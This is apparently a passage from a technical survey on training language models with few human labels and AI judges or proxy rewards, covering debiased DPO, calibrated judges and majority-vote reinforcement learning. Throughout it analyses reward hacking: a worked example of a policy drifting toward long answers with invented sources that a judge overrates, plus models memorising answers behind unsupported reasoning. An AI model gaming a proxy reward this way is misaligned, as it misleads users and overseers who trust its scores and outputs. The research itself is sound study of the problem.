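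The method doesn't assume anything about the judge's quality, but like other control variates, it requires the human-labelled pairs to come from the same distribution as the rest. It also requires a judge that wasn't trained on those pairs. A judge trained on the 200 pairs would match their human labels, so its measured bias would be close to zero even if it still made mistakes on the other pairs.

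### Limits on what a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that for yes-or-no scores, no unbiased method can make better use of a random human sample than the weighted version. The gain is therefore at most the control variate's factor of $1/(1-\rho^2)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the true ones. If the judge agrees with the true scores no more often than the evaluated model succeeds at its task, $\rho^2$ is at most one half, so the judge at best doubles the value of the human labels. In tests on two benchmarks, the limit calculated from the data stayed below two except when the strongest judges evaluated a much weaker model. Larger gains are possible where checking an answer is much easier than producing one.

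High agreement between AI and human labels doesn't guarantee that fewer human labels are needed. If a model is right 90% of the time and a judge approves 90% of its answers at random, the judge's labels match the correct ones on 82% of answers but provide no information about which answers are right.

The bias also depends on the model under evaluation. Dorner and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a judge marks other models' answers to yes-or-no questions by comparing them with its own. If those models correctly answer every question the judge gets right, and some it gets wrong, the judge ranks them in exactly the reverse order of accuracy. The same problem could arise during training as a policy becomes more accurate than its judge.

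### Direct preference optimisation

Training on preference labels requires correcting a loss instead of a single average. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a policy on preferences without fitting a separate reward model. Its starting point is the goal of maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

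where the KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ determines how much that distance costs. The best policy is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

This is the same as the idealised training run after $1/\beta$ steps. If the labels follow the judge's scores instead of the true reward, $\beta = 0.1$ gives the assistant from step 10, when it is close to its best, and $\beta = 0.01$ gives the assistant from step 100, when 79% of its answers are type C (long, with invented sources).

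The formula also works in reverse, because a policy's probabilities reveal the reward for which it would be the best policy. The implied reward difference between two answers is $\beta h$, where

$$h = \log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_2)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}$$

DPO puts this difference into the Bradley-Terry model. If $z = 1$ means that the judge or person preferred $y_1$, and $z = 0$ that they preferred $y_2$, the loss for one pair is

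$$\ell(z) = -\log\sigma\big((2z-1)\,\beta h\big)$$

### Pooling and training in sequence

Under pooling, the trainer minimises this loss over all the labels and treats them as equally reliable. Suppose the AI judge makes 400 comparisons between B (long, correct answers) and C, and always chooses C because it scores 0.05 higher. Experts relabel 100 randomly chosen pairs and choose C in 33 of them, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts from the true rewards. C is then preferred in 333 of the 400 pooled labels (83%), so DPO makes C more common. A small but consistent error in the judge's scores produces a large error in the labels. With this judge, experts would have to relabel about three quarters of the pairs before most labels favoured B.

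A trainer might instead use the AI labels first and the human ones afterwards. With perfect optimisation, the result depends on the reference policy in the second stage. If the reference is the policy from the first stage, which already contains the judge's preferences, the final policy is proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{(p(y)+r(y))/\beta}$$

when $\beta$ is the same in both stages. This has the same effect as adding the two rewards with equal weight, so the judge's bias remains but counts for less. If the trainer goes back to the original reference policy, $p$ disappears from the formula and the AI labels provide only a starting point.

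Both results assume there are enough human labels to learn $r$ for every kind of answer. With only a few labels, the second stage may not correct the judge's errors on the kinds of answers that people didn't label. Xia and colleagues didn't compare their method with this two-stage approach.

### The debiased loss

Xia and colleagues' method, debiased DPO, applies the idea of prediction-powered inference to the DPO loss:

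$$L(\pi) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(\hat z_i)}_{\text{AI labels}} \;-\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\big[\ell(\hat z_j) - \ell(z_j)\big]}_{\text{human correction}}$$

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{AI}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{H}}(y_1)}\cdot\frac{\pi_{\text{AI}}(y_2)}{\pi_{\text{H}}(y_2)}$$

- The **AI-label term** is the ordinary DPO loss on the large set. It has little noise but contains the judge's bias.
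- The **human correction** estimates how much the loss changes when the judge's labels replace human ones, and subtracts that amount. The bracket equals $(z_j - \hat z_j)\beta h$, so it is zero wherever the judge and the person agree.
- The **density ratio** $w$ is needed when the two sets contain answers from different policies, $\pi_{\text{AI}}$ and $\pi_{\text{H}}$. It gives more weight to human-labelled pairs that are more common in the AI-labelled set.

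When comparing B and C, the judge chooses C in all 300 pairs without expert labels. In the other 100 pairs, it chooses C in 67 more pairs than the experts do. The corrected share of votes for C is therefore 100% − 67% = 33%. This matches the experts' preferences, so DPO makes B more common.

For the learned policy to approach the best one as both sets grow, several conditions must hold:

- Human preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the network can represent the policy that they imply.
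- The same judge labels both sets, and its training did not include the human labels.
- The prompts in both sets come from the same distribution, because $w$ adjusts only for differences in the answers.
- The human-labelled set can contain every kind of pair that occurs in the AI-labelled set.
- The trainer knows the ratio $w$ or can estimate it accurately.

Xia and colleagues also bound the policy's shortfall in true reward. Leaving out factors for $\beta$ and for how well the two sets overlap, it is at most of order

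$$\sqrt{\frac{v}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{v\,\nu}{n}} + \sqrt{\nu}\,\lVert \hat w - w\rVert$$

where $v$ measures the flexibility of the policy network, $\nu$ is the rate of disagreement between judge and people, and $\hat w$ is the estimated ratio. The middle term might suggest that 20% disagreement makes each human label worth five. In the example of systems X and Y, however, the plain correction at that rate made 200 labels worth only about 250. The bound leaves out constants, and these matter here because the variance of a yes-or-no label is never more than 0.25.

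### When the density ratio is large

Suppose experts labelled 200 pairs from the assistant's starting policy, while the AI-labelled pairs come from step 50 of the idealised run, when 76% of answers are B and 24% are C. More than a third of the AI-labelled pairs then compare B with C, but fewer than one in 100 of the experts' pairs do. For such a pair,

$$w = \frac{0.76}{0.39}\times\frac{0.24}{0.01} \approx 47$$

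The experts' 200 pairs would typically include one or two comparisons of B with C, but about one time in five there would be none. Each one has a weight of 47/200, so one expert's choice can move the estimated bias by 23 percentage points. The correction is still right on average, but any one estimate may be useless.

This gets worse with real answers, because an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time. If the newer policy makes each of 200 tokens 2% more probable, the ratio for that answer is 52, and for a pair of such answers it is over 2,700. Capping the weights makes the estimate more stable but brings back some of the bias.

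The simplest solution is to choose the pairs for human labelling at random from the AI-labelled set, which makes $w$ equal to 1. Xia and colleagues did this in their main tests of debiased DPO, so those tests don't show how well the reweighting works.

### Results on text

The main tests covered positive film reviews, summaries of forum posts and single-turn dialogue, using models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. Xia and colleagues created the "AI" labels by reversing 40% of the original labels at random, then restored the original label for a random 20% of the pairs. In another dialogue test, a small Qwen model acted as the AI judge and a much larger one replaced the human labellers. The two models agreed on 62% of pairs.

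| Task | Pooled labels | Debiased DPO | All labels accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, labels from a weak model | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

The table shows win rates. Film reviews were compared with the starting model's output, while summaries and responses in the first dialogue test were compared with reference answers. A sentiment classifier or a language model decided the winner. Xia and colleagues ran some tests at two levels of randomness in the output, and the table shows results for the lower level. At the higher level, the gain over pooling was 18 points for summaries.

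The first three rows provide little evidence about bias because random reversals are noise. The comparison also leaves out a policy trained only on the 20% of accurate labels. At 40% disagreement, the plain correction gives a less precise average than human labels alone, so the AI labels may have contributed nothing. The last row is more informative because the weak model's errors could be systematic. In that row, the correction closed more than half of the gap between pooling and fully accurate labels.

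Xia and colleagues' other method, DIPO, directly estimates how often people would prefer the policy's answers to the reference policy's, without assuming the Bradley-Terry model. It generates new answers during training, so the weights on the human labels change with the policy, and the program caps them. In a summarisation test where the AI judge agreed with the stand-in for human labellers on 78% of pairs, the win rate rose from 77.6% with pooling to 79.0% with DIPO. Giving the human labels extra weight raised it to 82.4%, while fully accurate labels gave 84.3%.

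### DeDPO on image models

*DeDPO* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applies nearly the same loss to text-to-image models. It uses 5,000 image pairs, 25% labelled by humans and the rest by Qwen2.5-VL, a model that can read images. The human-labelled pairs are a random sample, so the loss has no density ratio. The next table shows PickScore, an automatic score from a model trained on human preferences, for two image models and two datasets.

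| Image model and dataset | 25% human labels only | Pooled | DeDPO | 100% human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD1.5, FiFA | 21.76 | 21.71 | 21.91 | 21.88 |
| SDXL, FiFA | 22.57 | 22.61 | 22.83 | 22.84 |
| SD1.5, HPDv2 | 21.61 | 21.69 | 21.66 | 21.61 |
| SDXL, HPDv2 | 22.48 | 22.52 | 22.55 | 22.53 |

On the FiFA dataset, DeDPO scored about 0.2 higher than pooling and matched training on four times as many human labels. On HPDv2, DeDPO scored almost the same as pooling, but so did training on four times as many human labels. In comparisons of SDXL images for 200 prompts, judged by Gemini 2.5 Flash with no human raters, DeDPO beat pooling 76% to 78% of the time on general preference and visual appeal.

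Pooling also got worse when Pham and colleagues added too many AI labels. With about 1,200 human labels, its score peaked at 21.82 when they added 8,000 AI-labelled pairs and fell to 21.69 when they added 98,000. DeDPO's score stayed between 21.89 and 21.96.

Some of DeDPO's gain probably comes from something other than the information in the AI labels, such as larger updates. CLIP, an older model that matches images with text, agreed with human labels only about half the time, so its labels were no better than coin flips and can't have taught the model what people like. DeDPO with CLIP's labels still scored 21.90 on SD1.5, well above the 21.76 for human labels alone. On SDXL, CLIP's labels gave no advantage over human labels alone, as the theory predicts.

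Larger updates are plausible because of how the loss handles disagreements between the human and the judge. Pham and colleagues show that the loss is equivalent to ordinary training with altered labels. When 25% of pairs have human labels, a human label of 1 that contradicts the judge becomes a target of 4, and a human label of 0 becomes −3. Across many similar pairs, these targets average out to the human preference. But no probability can reach 4 on a single pair, so a network that memorises its training pairs can keep lowering the loss by making its preference for a few human choices more extreme. Xia and colleagues' loss has the same weakness. Xia and colleagues' theory assumes a policy with limited flexibility, and Pham and colleagues trained for at most 1,000 steps.

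Both groups also prove stronger results in which AI labels become almost as useful as human ones. These results assume that the judge's error shrinks as the dataset grows, but a fixed judge's bias does not shrink with more data.

### Calibrating judges

A score is *calibrated* if it matches the observed frequency, so that about 80% of the answers with a score of 0.8 are correct. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's rates of true and false positives into the estimate. In the example with 20% disagreement, the judge chose X in 28 of the 96 pairs where people chose Y, and Y in 12 of the 104 pairs where people chose X. Solving the earlier equation for pass-or-fail rewards gives

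$$\frac{0.62 - 0.292}{1 - 0.292 - 0.115} \approx 55\%$$

This is close to the 54% from subtracting the bias. The method assumes that the error rates are the same in the 10,000 pairs without human labels as in the human-labelled ones, but an extension lets them vary between groups of answers.

*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) found that, on four benchmarks, calibrating a full panel of judges usually gave better probabilities than selecting a few accurate judges and calibrating those. On RewardBench 2, the log-loss, which penalises confident mistakes, was 0.006 for all 174 judges and 0.013 for the best five. In theory, a judge that is right 30% of the time is as useful as one that is right 70% of the time, because a trainer who knows the judge's accuracy can reverse its verdicts.

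These numbers look too good to generalise. On another benchmark, a majority vote that was right on only 70% of pairs reached a log-loss of 0.023 after calibration, which corresponds to giving the correct answer a probability of about 98%. Recalibrating one vote count could hardly achieve this unless nearly all the benchmark's labels are the same. If so, the calibration may reflect which label is most common rather than which judges are reliable.

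### Calibrated scores as rewards

Agnihotri and Kapoor used a calibrated judge to train a language model on mathematics. For each answer, the judge gives a probability $p_{\text{ok}}$ that the final result is correct, averaged over both orders of the options "correct" and "incorrect". The reward is

$$\sigma\big(a\,\text{logit}(p_{\text{ok}}) + b\big), \qquad \text{logit}(x) = \log\frac{x}{1-x}$$

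A single fit on 1,024 labelled answers from other models gave $a = 1.036$ and $b = -0.556$. With these values, a raw probability of 0.80 becomes a reward of 0.71.

This calibration changes the size of the differences between answers' scores but not their order. If the assistant's judge gives C 0.95 and B 0.90, C stays ahead after any such adjustment. Calibration also depends on the mix of answers. Scores around 0.95 might be right on average when most answers that receive them are good, but far too high once the policy produces mostly C.

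Agnihotri and Kapoor trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, for 100 steps and tested it on the benchmark MATH500.

| Reward during training | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge of similar size, also calibrated | 75.5% |
| Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge | 76.8% |
| Known correct answers | 76.9% |

Training with the judge thus worked about as well as training with the known answers, and the judge's average score never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. But the experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of calibration, since the ordinary judge went through the same procedure and the 1.3-point difference between the two was not statistically significant. Each reward had only one training run. Agnihotri and Kapoor's employer built the judge, which was also about 15 times larger than the policy.

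Calibration failed when Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems that the model usually got wrong. The judge's scores averaged 0.28, but 17% of the answers were correct. Accuracy on MATH500 reached 74.1%, compared with 75.3% for training on known answers, though the difference was not significant. They suggest recalibrating on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems. They haven't tested this in training, but on a fixed set of programming answers, 100 new labels reduced the average calibration error from 0.142 to 0.090.

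## Mixing checked answers and proxy scores in language model training

In mathematics and programming, a short program can supply the true label. It compares the model's final answer with a known one, or runs the model's code on tests, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Researchers call this *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The comparison takes almost no compute, but someone first has to work out the correct answer to every training question. The program can label every attempt at a question with a known answer but no attempts at other questions, so labels are sparse in a different way from the assistant example, where experts checked one answer in 100.

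GRPO, the usual algorithm, has the model attempt each question several times and compares the attempts with each other. The *advantage* of attempt $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover all attempts at that question. Attempts with a positive advantage become more probable. If all attempts get the same reward, the model learns nothing from the question.

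When a question has no known answer, the trainer can use one of three proxies:

- **Majority vote.** The most common final answer among the attempts counts as correct. The best-known method of this kind is TTRL.
- **Confidence.** An attempt earns more if the model was sure of each word. *Self-certainty*, for example, measures how far the model's probabilities for the next token are from uniform, averaged over the attempt.
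- **An AI judge**, as in the assistant example.

Votes and confidence come from the policy itself, so these proxies change whenever the policy does.

### How a vote entrenches a mistake

Suppose the correct answer to a question is 12. The model answers 12 in 40% of its attempts, 14 in 50% and something else in 10%. With enough attempts, 14 wins the vote. The table shows what happens next in the idealised training run.

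| Step | Probability of 14, majority vote | Probability of 12, majority vote | Probability of 12, known answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 73% | 22% | 64% |
| 2 | 88% | 10% | 83% |
| 5 | 99% | 0.5% | 99% |

The average proxy reward rises from 0.50 to 0.99 as the model gets worse. If 12 had started at 50% and 14 at 40%, rewarding the majority answer would have worked exactly as well as rewarding the known answer. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) argue from theory in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that all rewards of this kind strengthen the model's initial preferences. In their experiments, performance rose and then fell with every such method, and the model's prior knowledge determined when the fall began.

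The example is too pessimistic in one respect, because it treats the question in isolation. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, measured how much a question's own label matters when a model trains on many questions at once. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in its answers. The other questions caused the rest, since they all update the same parameters. In one batch, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer, but the update from majority voting still raised the expected true reward on 82% of them.

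Wrong votes do lasting damage if their errors push the parameters in a common direction. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of questions with a wrong majority and $B$ the number of questions in the batch. Let $\rho_e$ be the average alignment between the errors of different questions, and $\rho_g$ the average alignment between their true gradients. If errors and gradients are about equally large, the misdirected part of the update, relative to the true update, has size

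$$\sqrt{\varepsilon\,\frac{1 + (\varepsilon B - 1)\rho_e}{1 + (B-1)\rho_g}}$$

Wilson and colleagues measured $\rho_g = 0.022$ in one model. With that value and $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the result is 0.21 for 256 questions and 0.04 for 10,000 if the errors are unrelated. If the errors are as well aligned as the true gradients, the result is 0.35 for 256 questions and 0.30 for 10,000, so a larger batch hardly helps.

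On mathematics questions, the errors of majority voting were about as unrelated to one another as those of a random reward. In five models, the expected update from majority voting pointed in the same direction as the update from true rewards, within measurement error. Reversing up to 30% of the true rewards at random also preserved this direction, but reversing the same share by one rule for every question (the longest correct attempts and the shortest wrong ones) changed it. The update from a learned reward model, which favours the same kind of answer on every question, also differed measurably in direction. These results describe single updates; over a whole run, the model trained on known answers still ended ahead, measured by how often its majority answer to new questions was correct.

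### Which proxies collapsed

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models long enough to see what happens later in training. They removed the known answers to 1,024 questions and used either self-certainty or majority voting as the reward.

| Proxy | Model and subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | All combinations tested | Collapse |
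| Majority vote | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, mathematics and science | Improvement |
| Majority vote | Qwen2.5-3B, science | Temporary gains, then collapse after 500 steps |
| Majority vote | Other combinations | Failure |

After 500 steps, the policy collapsed to a single output, which guarantees agreement. The model that did not collapse had already been trained on an additional trillion tokens of mathematical text.

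Another experiment by Rahman and colleagues suggests that wrong labels do less harm when they stay fixed. They replaced some known answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer, which is what a mistaken majority vote would produce. With 30% of answers replaced, most results stayed close to those with clean labels, and the Qwen models kept improving on mathematics and science with up to 70% replaced. Majority-vote labels, however, can get worse as the policy does. *When Self-Belief Misleads* reports that the accuracy of these labels kept falling before its models collapsed, and that leaving out questions with a wrong majority stabilised training.

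Training before reinforcement learning also affects how much a model gains from majority voting. The Llama model gained only after it was fine-tuned on worked-out reasoning, and gained most when it was first trained on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. Fine-tuning on solutions without the reasoning did not have this effect.

The size of the question set may also matter. He et al. found that small sets avoided collapse, even when the model's initial preference was wrong on every question, but Wilson et al. expect errors to accumulate when training returns to the same questions.

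### TraPO: deciding which votes to trust

Training on some questions with known answers doesn't automatically make majority votes on other questions reliable. In *TRAPO*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 1,000 questions with known answers and reached an average accuracy of 39.4% on six mathematics benchmarks. Adding 3,000 questions without known answers gave 39.2% with majority-vote rewards and 40.0% at best with confidence rewards.

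Their method, TraPO, assumes that if the model is really learning to solve an unanswered question, its progress should resemble its progress on answered ones. It works as follows:

1. In each pass through the data, the program records a pass rate for every question. This is the share of attempts that are correct or, for unanswered questions, the share that agree with the majority.
2. For the first eight passes, the model trains only on answered questions, but the program records pass rates for all of them.
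3. The program then compares each unanswered question's series of pass rates with the average series for answered questions, using the cosine of the angle between the two.
4. The model trains on an unanswered question if its similarity is in the top 10% or at least 0.4. The series of trusted questions join the average.

The evidence is best in the initial phase, when unanswered questions don't yet influence the model, so growing agreement on one of them must come from what the model learned elsewhere. That evidence weakens once the model starts training on its own votes, because an entrenched mistake can then score as high as real learning. If the average series is 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, the mistaken answer 14, whose share of the vote grew from 0.50 to 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95, has a similarity of 0.98. The threshold of 0.4 is also lenient as written, since pass rates are never negative. With the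 same average series, even a question whose agreement fell from 0.9 to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 has a similarity of 0.64, which is above the threshold.

The selection was still informative in practice. Accuracy was more than 40% higher on the 10% of unanswered questions with the highest similarity than on the 10% with the lowest.

| Training | Known answers | Unanswered questions | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
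| None | 0 | 0 | 19.0% |
| Majority vote | 0 | 45,000 | 38.2% |
| Self-certainty | 0 | 45,000 | 38.3% |
| Known answers | 1,000 | 0 | 39.4% |
| TraPO | 1,000 | 3,000 | 42.6% |
| Known answers | 4,000 | 0 | 43.1% |
| TraPO | 4,000 | 12,000 | 45.6% |
| Known answers | 45,000 | 0 | 45.5% |

TraPO thus matched training on 45,000 known answers while using fewer than a tenth as many. But training on 4,000 known answers alone already came within 2.4 points of the full set, which leaves little room for any method to show a benefit. Yang and colleagues also point out that many passes over a small set can work better than fewer passes over a large one. A comparison at equal size is more informative, and there, with 4,000 questions in total, TraPO came within half a point of training with all the answers while using only a quarter of them.

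On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, unlabelled training collapsed within tens of steps while TraPO kept improving. But TraPO raised average accuracy only from 17.1% to 20.7%, and full labelling raised it only to 20.2%. Yang and colleagues recommend TraPO mainly for models that learn well from known answers. *GeoMin* (2026) describes a later method that assesses questions without known answers from how the features of correct and incorrect attempts differ on questions with them. It reports a gain of 4.1% over the strongest competing methods.

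### Choosing which questions to label

TraPO takes the set of known answers as given. *When Self-Belief Misleads* lets the trainer buy answers to selected questions during training, within a budget, and calls this reinforcement learning with active verifiable rewards (RLAVR). It measures the value of a label by how much the label would change the advantages:

$$s = \lVert A - \tilde A \rVert$$

Here $A$ contains the advantages computed from the known answer, and $\tilde A$ contains those computed from the majority vote. Suppose the known answer is 12, and in eight attempts the model answers 14 four times, 12 three times and something else once. Under the majority vote, each 14 gets an advantage of +1 and every other attempt gets −1. Under the known answer, each 12 gets +1.29 and every other attempt gets −0.77. The value of the label is $s = 5.3$, close to the maximum of 5.7.

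If the majority is right, $s$ is zero and obtaining the label would be a waste. If all eight attempts are wrong and the vote splits them, $s$ is 2.8. The label would then stop the model from learning a mistake, but there would be no correct attempt to reinforce.

For the simplest case, the paper also gives the cosine between the gradient from the vote and the true gradient as $1 - s^2/2G$ for $G$ attempts. In the example the cosine is −0.77, so on this question the vote moves the model largely against the true gradient.

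The trainer can't calculate $s$ without knowing the answer, so a method called CARE uses two small networks to predict $s$ from how the attempts divide among different answers, how long the attempts are, and the model's internal states.

- One network estimates the probability that the majority is right. In the mathematics experiments, the 10% to 25% of questions with the highest estimates keep their majority labels, and the program scales their advantages by that probability.
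- For the remaining questions, the other network predicts how many of the minority attempts are correct, which determines $s$. The trainer buys answers where the expected $s$ is highest, up to 20% of all questions.
- The model doesn't train on the questions left over.

Each purchased answer also serves as training data for the two networks. The next table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

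| Model | Majority vote only | 20% labels at random, votes for the rest | CARE, 20% labels | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 23.2% | 22.9% | 25.7% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 32.0% | 32.2% | 37.1% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.5% | 35.5% | 43.6% | 44.6% |

CARE beat random choice of labels by 2.8 to 8.1 points, but much of this advantage comes from discarding questions, not from choosing which ones to label. The random version kept the majority labels for all other questions, including wrong labels, and did no better than voting alone. Training only on its labelled questions worked better. Even a version that used the correct answers to calculate $s$ exactly reached only 39.5% on the largest model, because it also kept the majority labels for the remaining questions.

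On mathematics, CARE did worse with all three models when it used no majority-vote labels. On logic puzzles, CARE used none with the smallest model, which reached 21.0%, compared with 6.4% for random choice and 20.9% for full labelling.

### Adding an AI judge

An AI judge can also reward the unanswered questions. Shen, Tu and Wang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, have the judge read an attempt and answer yes or no to whether it is right. The reward comes from the probabilities of these two words:

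$$p = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no})}{\tau}\right)$$

With $\tau = 1$, probabilities of 60% for yes and 20% for no give a reward of 0.75. The program sets rewards below a chosen threshold to zero. The judge produces only one word per attempt, so it is fast enough to use throughout training.

The main student model, Galactica-125M, learned to solve school mathematics problems by writing short Python programs. Its training data had 7,356 questions with known answers from the benchmark GSM8K and about 385,000 questions without known answers. Some runs added a *reranker*, a model trained to estimate whether a solution to this kind of problem is correct. These runs did not train on SVAMP, a related benchmark.

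| Reward | GSM8K | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|
| Known answers | 30.5% | 31.3% |
| Judge | 33.1% | 44.7% |
| Known answers and judge | 35.1% | 40.7% |
| Judge and reranker | 40.7% | 50.7% |
| All three | 40.1% | 42.6% |

The judge helped mainly by making the extra questions usable. The student could train on more than 50 times as many problems, and it improved most on the benchmark it had not trained on. But judging may not be the best use of those problems, since treating GPT-4's answers to them as correct gave 36.0% on GSM8K, slightly more than using the known answers and the judge together.

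Known answers improved accuracy less, adding two points to the judge's result on GSM8K but nothing once the reranker was present. They more clearly improved stability. Shen and colleagues compared two student models in runs that used SVAMP's known answers. One model collapsed when trained on the judge alone, and both collapsed when trained on the reranker alone. Neither collapsed when the reward included known answers.

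Combining the two signals helped more on harder contest problems. Averaged over three years of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, Qwen3-0.6B scored 12.4% before training and 12.3% after training on 919 known answers. Training on the judge's scores instead gave 13.9% with the same 919 questions and 15.6% with about 14,000 more. Training on both known answers and the judge's scores gave 17.5%. Each year's contest has only 30 problems, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

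Known answers can also help a trainer interpret the judge's scores. *Range-GRPO* (2026) uses a small labelled set to turn the scores on unlabelled attempts into intervals that show how uncertain the reward is.

### When the check is only partial

Even in mathematics, a matching final answer doesn't prove that the reasoning was sound. Rahman and colleagues found that their Llama model quickly reached a high training reward, but many of its correct answers came after reasoning that didn't support them. The model had memorised answers and improved little on new problems. Programming tests also check only part of what matters, as the weak tests in Zhang's experiment did.

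Voting on answers may be impossible outside mathematics. He et al. note that many general tasks lack a suitable rule for deciding when two answers agree. For example, two of the assistant's correct answers to a medical question might not share a single sentence.

TraPO still worked when the unlabelled questions came from subjects other than mathematics. With 1,000 mathematics questions that had answers and 1,000 questions from other subjects that did not, it averaged 56.9% on three non-mathematical benchmarks, compared with 57.8% when all 2,000 had answers and 53.4% for the best method that used no answers. But those benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, so a program can still check and count the answers.

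*DECOMPOSERL* (Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro, 2026) trains a fact-checking model to break a claim into questions, answer them from a document and decide whether the document supports or refutes the claim. In one version, only 10% of the claims had a known verdict. On the rest, the model earned rewards for agreeing with the majority verdict and for the quality of its questions, which an AI judge helped assess. Accuracy on nine datasets was 84.6%, compared with 86.3% for full labelling and 83.7% for the untrained model, so training with a tenth of the labels achieved roughly a third of the gain from full labelling. The main results don't include a model trained on that tenth alone, so the unlabelled claims may have contributed little.

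A correct verdict is also weak evidence of good work. With two options, a random guess is often right, and Roy Dipta and colleagues point out that a model can reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. They therefore have a judge assess the intermediate questions, but acknowledge that the policy could inherit the judge's blind spots.

In the assistant example, a partial check and a judge can fail together. If the check compares only the conclusion, an answer of type C (long, with invented sources) passes whenever its conclusion is right. The judge also prefers C, so adding checked answers would not correct its preference. The judge would make this error on every topic, whereas wrong votes on different mathematics problems have little in common. According to Wilson and colleagues' analysis, larger batches would average out the wrong votes but not the preference for invented sources.

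## What happens where no true label reaches

True labels can correct a judge's preference for invented sources only if some of the labelled answers contain invented sources. *Coverage* is the extent to which true labels include the kinds of behaviour a policy produces. Labels for random answers from the starting policy cover that policy fairly well, but they may hardly cover the policy that training produces. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, explains reward hacking in these terms. The optimised policy finds styles, lengths or loopholes that were rare among the labelled answers, and the reward model has to extrapolate to them.

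*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* expresses coverage as a number, $\kappa$ (kappa). Let $\hat r$ be the reward that the policy trains on, such as the proxy plus a learned correction. If a policy $\pi$ gives no answer more than $\kappa$ times as often as that answer occurs in the labelled data, then for one-step episodes

$$|J_r(\pi) - J_{\hat r}(\pi)| \;\le\; \kappa\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{data}}\,|r(y) - \hat r(y)|$$

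Suppose the trainer has removed all of the AI judge's errors except the one on C (long answers with invented sources). The average error on the starting policy is then only $0.01 \times 0.85 = 0.0085$. But a policy that always answers C makes C 100 times as common, so $\kappa$ is 100 and the bound is $100 \times 0.0085 = 0.85$, which is exactly how much $\hat r$ overrates this policy.

### A hundred labels that miss C

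The argument for expecting trouble where labels are missing runs as follows:

1. True labels correct the proxy for the kinds of behaviour they include.
2. For all other behaviour, the corrected reward is either the proxy's own score or whatever the network extrapolates.
3. Training makes the highest-scoring behaviour more common.
4. The policy therefore moves towards behaviour that the proxy overrates and no label has corrected.

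In the assistant example, suppose experts check 100 random answers from the starting policy. The chance that none of them is a C is $0.99^{100} = 0.37$. If none is, the labels correct the judge's scores for A, B and D but leave its score for C unchanged.

| Answer | Judge's score | Corrected reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: short, correct | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| B: long, correct | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
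| C: long, with invented sources | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| D: short, wrong | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Three of the four scores are now exact, but C still ranks first, and its lead over B has grown from 0.05 to 0.15. The incomplete correction has made things worse, since in the idealised training run C makes up half of the answers after 29 steps on the corrected reward, compared with 73 steps on the judge's own scores.

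About 300 labels would include at least one C with 95% probability. If C were a hundred times rarer, at one answer in 10,000, the same probability would require about 30,000 labels. But C would make up half of the answers after 60 training steps, only about twice as many steps as before. The number of labels needed to find a behaviour grows in proportion to its rarity, while the amount of training needed to make it common grows only with the logarithm of its rarity.

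Once half of the answers are C, ten fresh labels from the current policy would miss C only about one time in a thousand, which is the advantage of PBRR's comparisons. But by then the policy's average true reward has already fallen from 0.65 before training to 0.45.

In the example, a single label is enough to correct an entry in a table of four scores, but a neural network needs many more. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons helped, but training four times on the same ones did not.

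### Two true rewards that fit the same labels

A better way of fitting the correction would not solve the problem by itself. Suppose C's unfamiliar sources might be real, in which case it would deserve the judge's score of 0.95. If none of the 100 labelled answers is a C, the labels are equally likely whether C's true reward is 0.95 or the original 0.10. Any method will therefore produce the same policy in both cases. If that policy answers C with probability $s$ and B otherwise, its loss is $0.70s$ when C is bad and $0.15(1-s)$ when C is good, and no value of $s$ makes both losses zero.

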